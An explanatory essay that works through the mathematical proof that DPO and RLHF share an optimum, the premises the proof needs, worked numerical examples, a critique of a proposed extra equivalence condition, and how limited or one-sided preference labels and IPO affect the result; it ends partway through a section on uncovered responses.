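# Is DPO equivalent to RLHF? The proof, its conditions, and its limits in multi-turn dialogue and strategic tasks

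## How a language model is trained on human preferences

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model continues documents fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, because it was only trained to continue text. A later phase, post-training, makes it follow instructions more reliably. The qualities of a good answer are often hard to write down as rules, but people can usually pick the better of two answers, and several post-training methods use such comparisons.

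The best-known method of training a language model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shorter method, DPO, which trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. The paper also proved that the two methods have the same optimum, which people often shorten to the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

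### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the pipeline that most later work followed. The OpenAI team used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them on about 13,000 prompts. We can then treat the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy π_ref, to measure later changes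 against.

Writing good answers takes skill and time, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The next step uses such judgements. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, with six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence about which response is better, and a method that learns from such labels must account for the noise.

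### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the difference between two scores fixes how often people choose one response over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

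The right-hand side is the logistic function, σ, of the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each response wins half the time. If A scores 2 points more than B, people should choose A in 1 / (1 + e⁻²) of cases, which is 88%. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same result as scores of 2 and 0.

Giving each response a single score is a substantive assumption about people's preferences. It implies that the gaps between scores add up, so if A beats B 88% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, A must beat C 98% of the time. The model cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

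To estimate the scores, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and response. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the preferred response 2 points lower. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and does so more strongly when the model scores the preferred response lower. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores to make the contractors' demonstrations average zero.

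Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human preferences by splitting the contractors into five groups and leaving one out of training. The models predicted the choices of the contractors whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. This accuracy is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. However, it is an average over responses like those in the data, and the next stage of training can push the policy towards very different responses.

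### Optimising the policy, and what the penalty does

In the second stage of RLHF the developers look for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, and β is a positive number that sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. If training makes a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy, its log ratio is 2.3. The penalty for that response is then 0.23 points of reward at β = 0.1 and 2.3 points at β = 1. The larger penalty exceeds the reward gap at which people choose the higher-reward response 88% of the time.

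ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* gives the main reason for the penalty: developers fit the reward model on a very limited subset of the possible responses, and its scores are unreliable elsewhere. Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards text that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The choice of β therefore depends on how far developers trust the reward model. With a large β, the policy barely changes. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a small β leaves room for over-optimisation.

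In this setup, each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score, and does not include the user's next message. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit.

A response is a string of discrete tokens drawn at random, so developers cannot use ordinary calculus to pass the score back through the text to the policy. They use reinforcement learning instead, usually an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic or value network, estimates the final score from each point in a response. Where the outcome beats the estimate, PPO makes the tokens that followed more probable, and where it falls short, less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probabilities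 outside a narrow band, which guards against destructively large updates. The cycle then repeats with new responses. This takes a lot of computation and memory, because the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic all have to run, and the policy has to write its responses token by token. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for faster RLHF, counts six separate model operations in every iteration. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) put the memory needs of PPO at more than three times those of supervised fine-tuning. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters would need 220 gigabytes, when the processors they were using had 80 gigabytes each. They also found PPO erratic, and on one dataset of questions and answers, models often learned to repeat themselves.

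Some of these computational demands come from PPO rather than from reinforcement learning in general. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that recent reasoning systems mostly do without a critic. A common replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. GRPO still requires the policy to generate text throughout training, and a way to score that text.

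### What DPO removes

DPO uses the same preference pairs, Bradley-Terry assumption, reference policy and β as RLHF, but drops the separate reward model, the critic, text generation during training and the reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains the model with a single classification loss, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the reference policy. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes this as collapsing the reward-model and reinforcement-learning steps into one. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its probabilities once, before training, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half.

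DPO's practical appeal has lasted. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct among the models that used DPO or a variant of it, along with Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 from 2025. His opinion, as an experienced practitioner, is that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one. This seems to conflict with the claim by Rafailov and colleagues that their simple loss can optimise the RLHF objective "exactly". If both statements are right, they must be about different things.

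### Offline, online and on-policy training

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning the dataset is complete before training starts. In online training, the current policy generates new responses during training, and a person, a reward model or some other judge evaluates them. A response is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if an earlier version or a different model did. A fixed set of responses from the reference policy is on-policy for the first update, because training starts from that model, but becomes less so with each later update.

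Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied training between offline and online. They used one copy of the model to generate responses while another copy trained, and refreshed the generating copy after every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when the generating copy is never refreshed. They call training with values such as 5, 10 or 100 semi-online.

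Arguments about DPO and RLHF often conflate three choices: whether to use a separate reward model, sample new responses from the policy during training, and update the policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm. RLHF with PPO does all three and DPO as published does none, so comparing only these two methods cannot show which choice causes a difference between them. Developers can, however, use some of the three without the others.

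| Procedure | Separate reward model | Fresh responses during training | Reinforcement-learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO as published | no | no | no |
| DPO on fixed pairs, with a reward model as labeller | yes | no | no |
| Online DPO, with people as labellers | no | yes | no |
| Online DPO, with a reward model as labeller | yes | yes | no |
| RLHF with PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO on mathematics, with an automatic answer checker | no | yes | yes |

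Lanchantin and colleagues compared several of these combinations. They started every run from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For open-ended instructions, they used the same reward model either to pick the best and worst responses for DPO or to supply scores for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers against a baseline, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, GRPO to 75.2% and online DPO to 83.1%. Fresh responses are the likely cause of the 30-point gap between the two forms of DPO, since both used the same reward model and neither used reinforcement learning. Refreshing the responses only every ten updates still gave 81.6%.

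Online DPO's lead over GRPO is less certain. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark, GRPO scored 54.3 and online DPO 50.4, with GPT-4o as the judge. The experiments also cover only one starting model, and Lanchantin and colleagues observed that answers grew longer during training because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The gap between offline and online training is large enough to hold despite these limitations, at least for this model.

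### Three meanings of "equivalent"

*RLHF without RL* argues that supervised learning on the comparison pairs and reinforcement learning against the reward model are equivalent in terms of information. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model being trained generates the responses, and a reward model that developers fitted to the original comparisons scores them, so no new human judgement enters.

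This correctly describes where the human information comes from in a single round of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, which does add information. But two procedures can start from the same information and produce different models. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, one reward model supplied every label, yet the final scores of offline and online DPO still differed by 30 points.

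DPO and RLHF could be "equivalent" in at least three senses. First, they may have the same optimum, so that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the policy that is best by one standard is also best by the other. Rafailov and colleagues used "exactly" in this sense. Second, the two methods may give the same result from the same finite data. This is a stronger claim, because real datasets hold some tens of thousands of noisy preference pairs and each method can make its own errors in learning from them. Third, they may produce the same behaviour in use, on prompts unlike those in the data and with users who write back. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left open how a DPO policy generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with one that learns from an explicit reward function.

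A proof about the optimum does not by itself establish either of the other claims. In which of these senses are DPO and RLHF equivalent, and under what conditions?

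## The proof that DPO and RLHF share one optimum

The proof by Rafailov and colleagues is short because the RLHF optimum has a formula that predates DPO. A post in ICLR Blogposts describes the formula as well known in reinforcement learning, under the name Boltzmann policy, and raises the question of why DPO came almost four years after RLHF.

### A formula for the best policy

Take one prompt x and a fixed reward function r. RLHF looks for the response probabilities that maximise

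Σ π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which favours high-reward responses, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) is the partition function, the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. It has the same value for every response to a given prompt.

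To see that no other policy does better, use the definition of π* to replace r in the objective. The objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has a single maximum, at π = π*.

Suppose there are only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1.

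| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | log(optimal / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 3.776, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. This policy has an average reward of 1.534 and a penalty of 0.205, for a net of 1.329. The reference policy has no penalty, but its average reward is only 1.1. A policy that always answers B has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.204, for a net of 0.796. If β were 0.1, the optimal policy would answer B more than 99.9% of the time. If β were 10, the optimal probabilities would be 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, close to the reference probabilities.

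Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum covers every text the model could write. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning to approach π* by trial and error, even though they know its formula.

### Solving for the reward

DPO uses the same formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

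The last column of the table contains the first term on the right-hand side. Each entry is below the true reward by log Z, which is 1.33. The gaps between entries are still correct, with B 1 point above A and A 1 point above C.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only these gaps. When one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The chance that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is then

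σ( β log( π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

For B against A this is σ(1), or 73%, as the original rewards imply. The uncomputable sum has disappeared, and what remains is a statement about people's choices in terms of two language models. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, this gives the DPO loss:

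−log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This is the loss that developers use to train a reward model, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They also derive a version for rankings of more than two responses. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings, and the partition function cancels there too.

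### What a training step does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters the loss fastest. With r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient for one pair is

−β · σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

A step against this gradient raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The σ term is a weight that scales the step. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 points lower.

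The weight keeps DPO from ruining the model. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. Asked to summarise forum posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

The weight also determines where training settles. In the example, people choose B over A 73% of the time. Let g be the gap in implicit reward between B and A. The labels favouring B push g up with a strength of 0.73 · σ(−g), and the labels favouring A push it down with a strength of 0.27 · σ(g). The two balance when σ(g) = 0.73, which means g = 1, the true reward gap. At that point the policy gives A and B the same odds as the RLHF formula does. If every label favoured B, no labels would push g down, and it would grow without limit.

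### Why the change of variables loses nothing

An ordinary reward model can give any score to any response, but DPO only considers rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues use two lemmas and a theorem to address whether this restriction rules out reward functions that people's preferences might require. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt gives an equivalent reward function.

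Their Lemma 1 shows that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences, since adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the gap between them. Lemma 2 shows that they also have the same optimal policy. The extra 5 points multiply both the numerator in the formula for π* and the normalizer Z by exp(5/β), so the factor cancels.

Under Theorem 1, every class of equivalent reward functions has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Subtracting β log Z from any function in the class gives that member. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each class has only one such member. In the example, the rewards (1, 2, 0), (6, 7, 5) and (−0.33, 0.67, −1.33) for A, B and C are all equivalent, but only the last set corresponds to probabilities that sum to 1.

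Fitting an unrestricted reward function and fitting an unrestricted policy with the DPO loss are therefore the same optimization problem in different notation. RLHF first finds the class of reward functions that best fits the labels, then uses reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for that class. DPO finds the same policy directly.

The same algebra suggests one reason PPO is unstable. The term β log Z does not affect the optimum, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that failing to subtract it from the reward can make the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning very noisy. Developers compensate by training a value network, which can be hard to optimise, or by subtracting the score of a human-written answer. DPO's implicit reward already has β log Z subtracted.

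### The premises

The theorem about reward functions needs only a positive β and a reference policy that rules nothing out. The larger claim, that DPO and RLHF both end at the best policy for people's actual preferences, requires more:

- **Bradley-Terry preferences.** People really do choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- **An unrestricted policy class.** The derivation maximises over every possible assignment of probabilities to responses. A real network can represent only some of them.
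- **Ample data with coverage.** There are enough labels for the observed choices to match people's true preference rates, and the comparisons link all the responses that matter. If nobody compares C with A or B, the loss does not determine how probable C should be.
- **Exact minimisation.** DPO reaches the lowest point of its loss. RLHF does the same for its reward model and then finds the true maximum of its objective.
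- **One response per prompt.** The formula has no place for a user's reply.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) states that the equivalence is exact if both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and the labels follow people's true preference probabilities. Public datasets often fail the first requirement because some other model wrote the responses. When the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference policy, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

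Hu and colleagues also checked the equivalence numerically in a setting small enough to satisfy the premises. They used three possible responses with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and trained one policy with the DPO loss and another with the RLHF objective and the correct reward. The two policies differed negligibly. The researchers then added the same penalty on large values to both, to imitate weight decay, a common way to restrain a network during training. The policies moved apart, and the distance grew with the penalty. The equivalence can therefore fail when the policy is restricted, even if both methods have the same restriction.

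### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues accompanied the proof with experiments on three tasks.

In the first, a GPT-2 model was given the opening words of film reviews and had to continue them positively. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs, so the true reward was known, and the researchers could measure how much reward each method obtained for a given divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, higher even than a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Since that version of PPO had the correct reward and the same objective, it shared DPO's optimum, and its lower reward must come from imperfect optimisation.

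The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO changed less. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when told to pick a concise summary, but only 47% when told just to pick the better one, so DPO's lead was small enough for a change of wording to reverse it.

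Rafailov and colleagues also tested both summarisation models on news articles, which were not part of either model's preference training. The DPO model won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries, and the PPO model won 26%.

For dialogue, the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and tested it only on conversations with a single exchange. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. The researchers compared DPO with PPO only indirectly, because a publicly available PPO model did no better than the base model. They sampled 128 answers per question, kept the one with the highest reward, and treated this as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better.

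ICLR Blogposts judged these experiments too small to be very convincing, and gave more weight to the larger models that soon followed, such as Zephyr 7B and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2. The Tülu 2 team reported that DPO stayed stable at that size and improved open-ended answers, though the model lost some ability in languages other than English. These results are evidence that DPO works, but they do little to test the theorem, because a win rate does not show whether two policies assign the same probabilities.

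### A proposed further condition

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that the proof depends on another, unstated assumption. They argue that the DPO and RLHF objectives are equivalent if and only if, for every pair in the data, the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

Their argument starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Let d(π) be the log probability that a policy π gives the preferred response, minus the log probability it gives the rejected one. A positive d means that the policy favours the preferred response. The formula implies

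d(π*) = d(π_ref) + (reward gap) / β

The second term on the right is positive, because people prefer the response with the higher reward. But if the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the sum is still negative, and the RLHF optimum also favours that response. Yang and colleagues therefore require d(π_ref) to exceed −(reward gap)/β for every pair.

They then argue that the two optima coincide only when the condition holds for every pair. If it does, the RLHF optimum agrees with people's choices and fits the Bradley-Terry model, and the shape of the DPO loss ensures that its minimum has the same value of d on every pair. If the condition fails for some pair, starting from the RLHF optimum and moving a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one lowers the DPO loss for that pair, so the RLHF optimum cannot be the minimum of the DPO loss. On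 their account, DPO keeps raising d without limit, while RLHF stops at a negative value.

Yang and colleagues warn that training can leave a policy in an "undesirable solution space", where it favours the preferred response more than the reference policy does but still gives it less probability than the rejected one. A policy in this region has a lower loss than at the start of training, so the loss curve doesn't show the problem. The gradient weight also shrinks as the policy improves on the reference, so training may stall before the preferred response becomes more likely than the rejected one.

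### Checking the condition with numbers

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference policy gives the preferred one a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.98, the reward gap is 2, and β is 1. Then d(π_ref) is −3.89, which is below −2, so the condition fails and the theorem of Yang and colleagues predicts that DPO and RLHF will disagree.

For RLHF, the formula multiplies 0.02 by exp(2), which gives 0.148, and leaves 0.98 as it is. The preferred response then has probability 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.98), or 0.13. For DPO, suppose we have unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, so people choose the preferred response 88% of the time and the other response 12% of the time. The middle column below gives the average DPO loss for several policies.

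| Probability of the preferred response | Loss when labels split 88 to 12 | Loss when every label favours the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.13 (RLHF optimum) | 0.365 | 0.127 |
| 0.29 | 0.406 | 0.049 |
| 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| 0.98 | 0.928 | 0.0004 |

The middle column is lowest at 0.13, exactly the RLHF optimum. DPO and RLHF agree although the condition fails.

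The right-hand column shows how Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they calculate how the loss changes as probability moves to the preferred response, they leave out the 12% of labels that favor the other response, and those labels stop DPO at 0.13.

This step of their proof also doesn't use the failed condition. With one-sided labels, moving probability to the preferred response lowers the DPO loss whichever response the reference policy favours. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, the condition holds, and RLHF with the true reward gives the preferred response a probability of 0.88. DPO on one-sided labels still pushes that probability towards 1.

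The "if and only if" therefore fails under either reading of the data. The condition isn't necessary, because DPO and RLHF agree without it when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It isn't sufficient either, because with one-sided labels DPO departs from the true RLHF optimum even when the condition holds. The one-sided comparison is also uneven, because RLHF uses the true reward. A reward model fitted freely to the same labels would also widen the reward gap without limit, and the policy optimised against it would give the preferred response a probability that moves towards 1.

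In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that DPO's substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. Their argument depends on the claim that DPO's optimum lies at infinity. This can happen with real data. Hu and colleagues observe that some public datasets have only one label per pair, and that the exact minimiser of the DPO loss then does not depend on the reference policy. But the cause is too few labels, not a reference policy that favours the wrong response.

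### What the condition reveals about alignment

The condition instead determines whether the optimum that DPO and RLHF share makes the response people prefer in each pair the more probable one. In the example, people prefer one response 88% of the time, but the optimal policy under either method produces it 13% of the time, because the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. If β were below 0.51, the preferred response would be the more probable one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF also has this property and describe the result as the correct trade-off for its objective.

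It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Yang and colleagues examined a standard preference dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β at 0.1, and found that 45.5% of pairs failed their condition. The average of (reward gap)/β was 0.20, while the values of d(π_ref) had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the rewards could hardly affect whether a pair met the condition. That average implies a reward gap of 0.02, at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. Either the labels were nearly random or, more plausibly, the reward scores were not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

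The large spread probably comes from differences in response length. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a longer response usually has a much lower probability than a shorter one, whatever its quality. A failure rate near one half is roughly what one would expect if the relative probability of two texts had little to do with which one people prefer. I would not read the 45.5% as the share of cases in which the model behaves badly, because a model can give a good answer in many different wordings, each of them improbable.

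### The constrained variant

To make the policy favour the preferred response, Yang and colleagues add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a high d on the pairs in the data, with a weight γ. Their method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), has the loss

−log σ( β · [ d(π_θ) − d(π_ref) ] − m )

where the margin m is γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ). The policy now has to exceed the reference policy's d by an additional amount, which is largest when the reference policy finds the responses improbable. With γ = 0 the method is ordinary DPO.

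In the two-response example, a γ of about 0.04 is enough to make both responses equally probable. At 0.25, the value in their main experiments, the preferred response would have a probability above 0.9999, even though 12% of people choose the other. CPO therefore optimizes a different objective from RLHF, and favors the majority's choice much more than the strength of the preference warrants. Yang and colleagues caution that following the labels more strictly may amplify the biases in them.

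The margin is also approximate. The exact margin contains the probabilities of the unknown optimal policy, so CPO uses those of the reference policy instead. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, but only when γ is very small relative to β. At γ = 0.25, their proof requires a β above 1.3 even in the most favourable case. They also derive E-CPOC, a version with a hard constraint, but have not yet tested it experimentally.

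On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO did slightly better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with length-corrected win rates of 26.6% and 25.1%. Its lead was larger on Arena-Hard, at 32.6% against 28.9%. Yang and colleagues then deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. From these starting points, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%, and CPO's was 24% to 28%. More pairs also stayed in the undesirable region during training under DPO than under CPO.

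These results support the argument's practical claims that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference policy and that a margin helps. They cannot show whether DPO and RLHF differ, because the comparison included no model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Exact RLHF with the same β would also be constrained by the damaged reference policy, as the formula for π* shows.

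## When preference data are limited

The proof relies on two assumptions about the preference data: people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there are plenty of labels with good coverage. Real datasets don't fully meet either assumption. A shortfall breaks the equivalence between DPO and RLHF only if it affects the two methods differently.

### Preferences that no single score fits

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, and no set of scores can produce these rates.

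Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model even if no group of raters prefers a different order. Suppose half the raters follow the model, with a reward gap of 2 between A and B and another 2 between B and C, while the other half choose at random. Together, they choose A over B 69% of the time, and B over C equally often. The model predicts from these rates that they choose A over C 83% of the time, but they actually do so 74% of the time.

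RLHF fits its reward model under the same assumption, so it makes the same error. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite set of rewards fits the preferences best. In the circular example, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and both methods return the reference policy. When preferences don't follow the model, the shared optimum may therefore not be what people want.

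### One-sided labels

The condition that rewards be finite excludes a common case, where every label for a pair favors the same response. This always happens when a pair has only one label, as in many datasets, and it can happen by chance when a pair has several. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three raters will all make the same choice 52% of the time. The observed preference rate is then 100%, which the Bradley-Terry model can match only with an infinite reward gap.

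An infinite reward gap removes the effect of the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of two responses by exp(gap/β), which grows without bound as the gap grows, however large β is. Azar and colleagues point out that a response that never wins a comparison likewise falls to zero probability. They expect such responses to be common because a language model can produce so many responses that most of those in a dataset appear only once or twice.

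The problem appeared in an experiment with three responses and one label for each pair, where the labels ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to the top-ranked response at every value of β tested.

An unrestricted reward model would have the same problem, but Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit. For example, if the reward scores of two responses differ by only 3 points, β = 10, and the reference probabilities are equal, RLHF gives the preferred response a probability of 0.57 instead of 1.

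But DPO would also give 0.57 if training stopped when the implicit rewards were 3 points apart, and Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. The difference due to underfitting therefore comes from how developers train models with each method. A separate reward model lets them restrain the reward without also restraining the policy, whereas DPO uses one network for both.

DPO seems to depend on stopping training early enough. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) used DPO with β = 0.01 to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The experiment included no model trained with PPO, so it does not show whether RLHF would have declined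 less on the same labels.

### Identity Preference Optimization

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to keep the KL penalty effective. It replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats another response drawn from a fixed comparison policy. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so no label can make it infinite. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with this alternative reward, minimised without reinforcement learning by a change of variables like DPO's. The loss for one pair is

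( d(π_θ) − d(π_ref) − 1/(2β) )²

where d is again the log probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Each label asks the policy to raise d by a fixed, finite amount. When labels disagree, the squared loss averages their targets.

The table shows the probability each method's optimum assigns to the preferred response when there are only two responses and the reference policy assigns 0.5 to each.

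| Share of labels for the preferred response | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

With β = 10, going from 99% to 100% agreement moves DPO from 0.61 to certainty, and hardly changes IPO.

IPO optimises a different reward, so it does not share an optimum with standard RLHF. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) also criticises IPO for setting the same target whether one response in a pair is barely better or far better. Averaging over many labels for each pair would restore the difference, but that is impossible when each pair has only one label. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still assign a higher probability to the rejected response, if the reference policy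 favoured that response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability. This is a consequence of an effective KL penalty, as it was for DPO and RLHF.

IPO is derived without the Bradley-Terry model, so it might also handle circular preferences better. Azar and colleagues tested this with four responses. Three formed a circle, in which the first beat the second 99% of the time, and the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. They report that IPO chose the fourth response and DPO chose the first at β = 0.1. However, the DPO loss does not imply this result if all pairs are equally common, because the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by average win rate, as IPO does. The fourth response has the highest average, so the difference probably came from sampling or training.

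A later, online version of IPO is relevant to circular preferences. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm that treats alignment as a game between policies and looks for an equilibrium.

### Responses the data do not cover

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to the two responses in a pair. If training halves both probabilities, neither loss changes, and the lost probability goes to other responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to both methods, arguing that they keep the ratio near its reference value but not the probability of each response.

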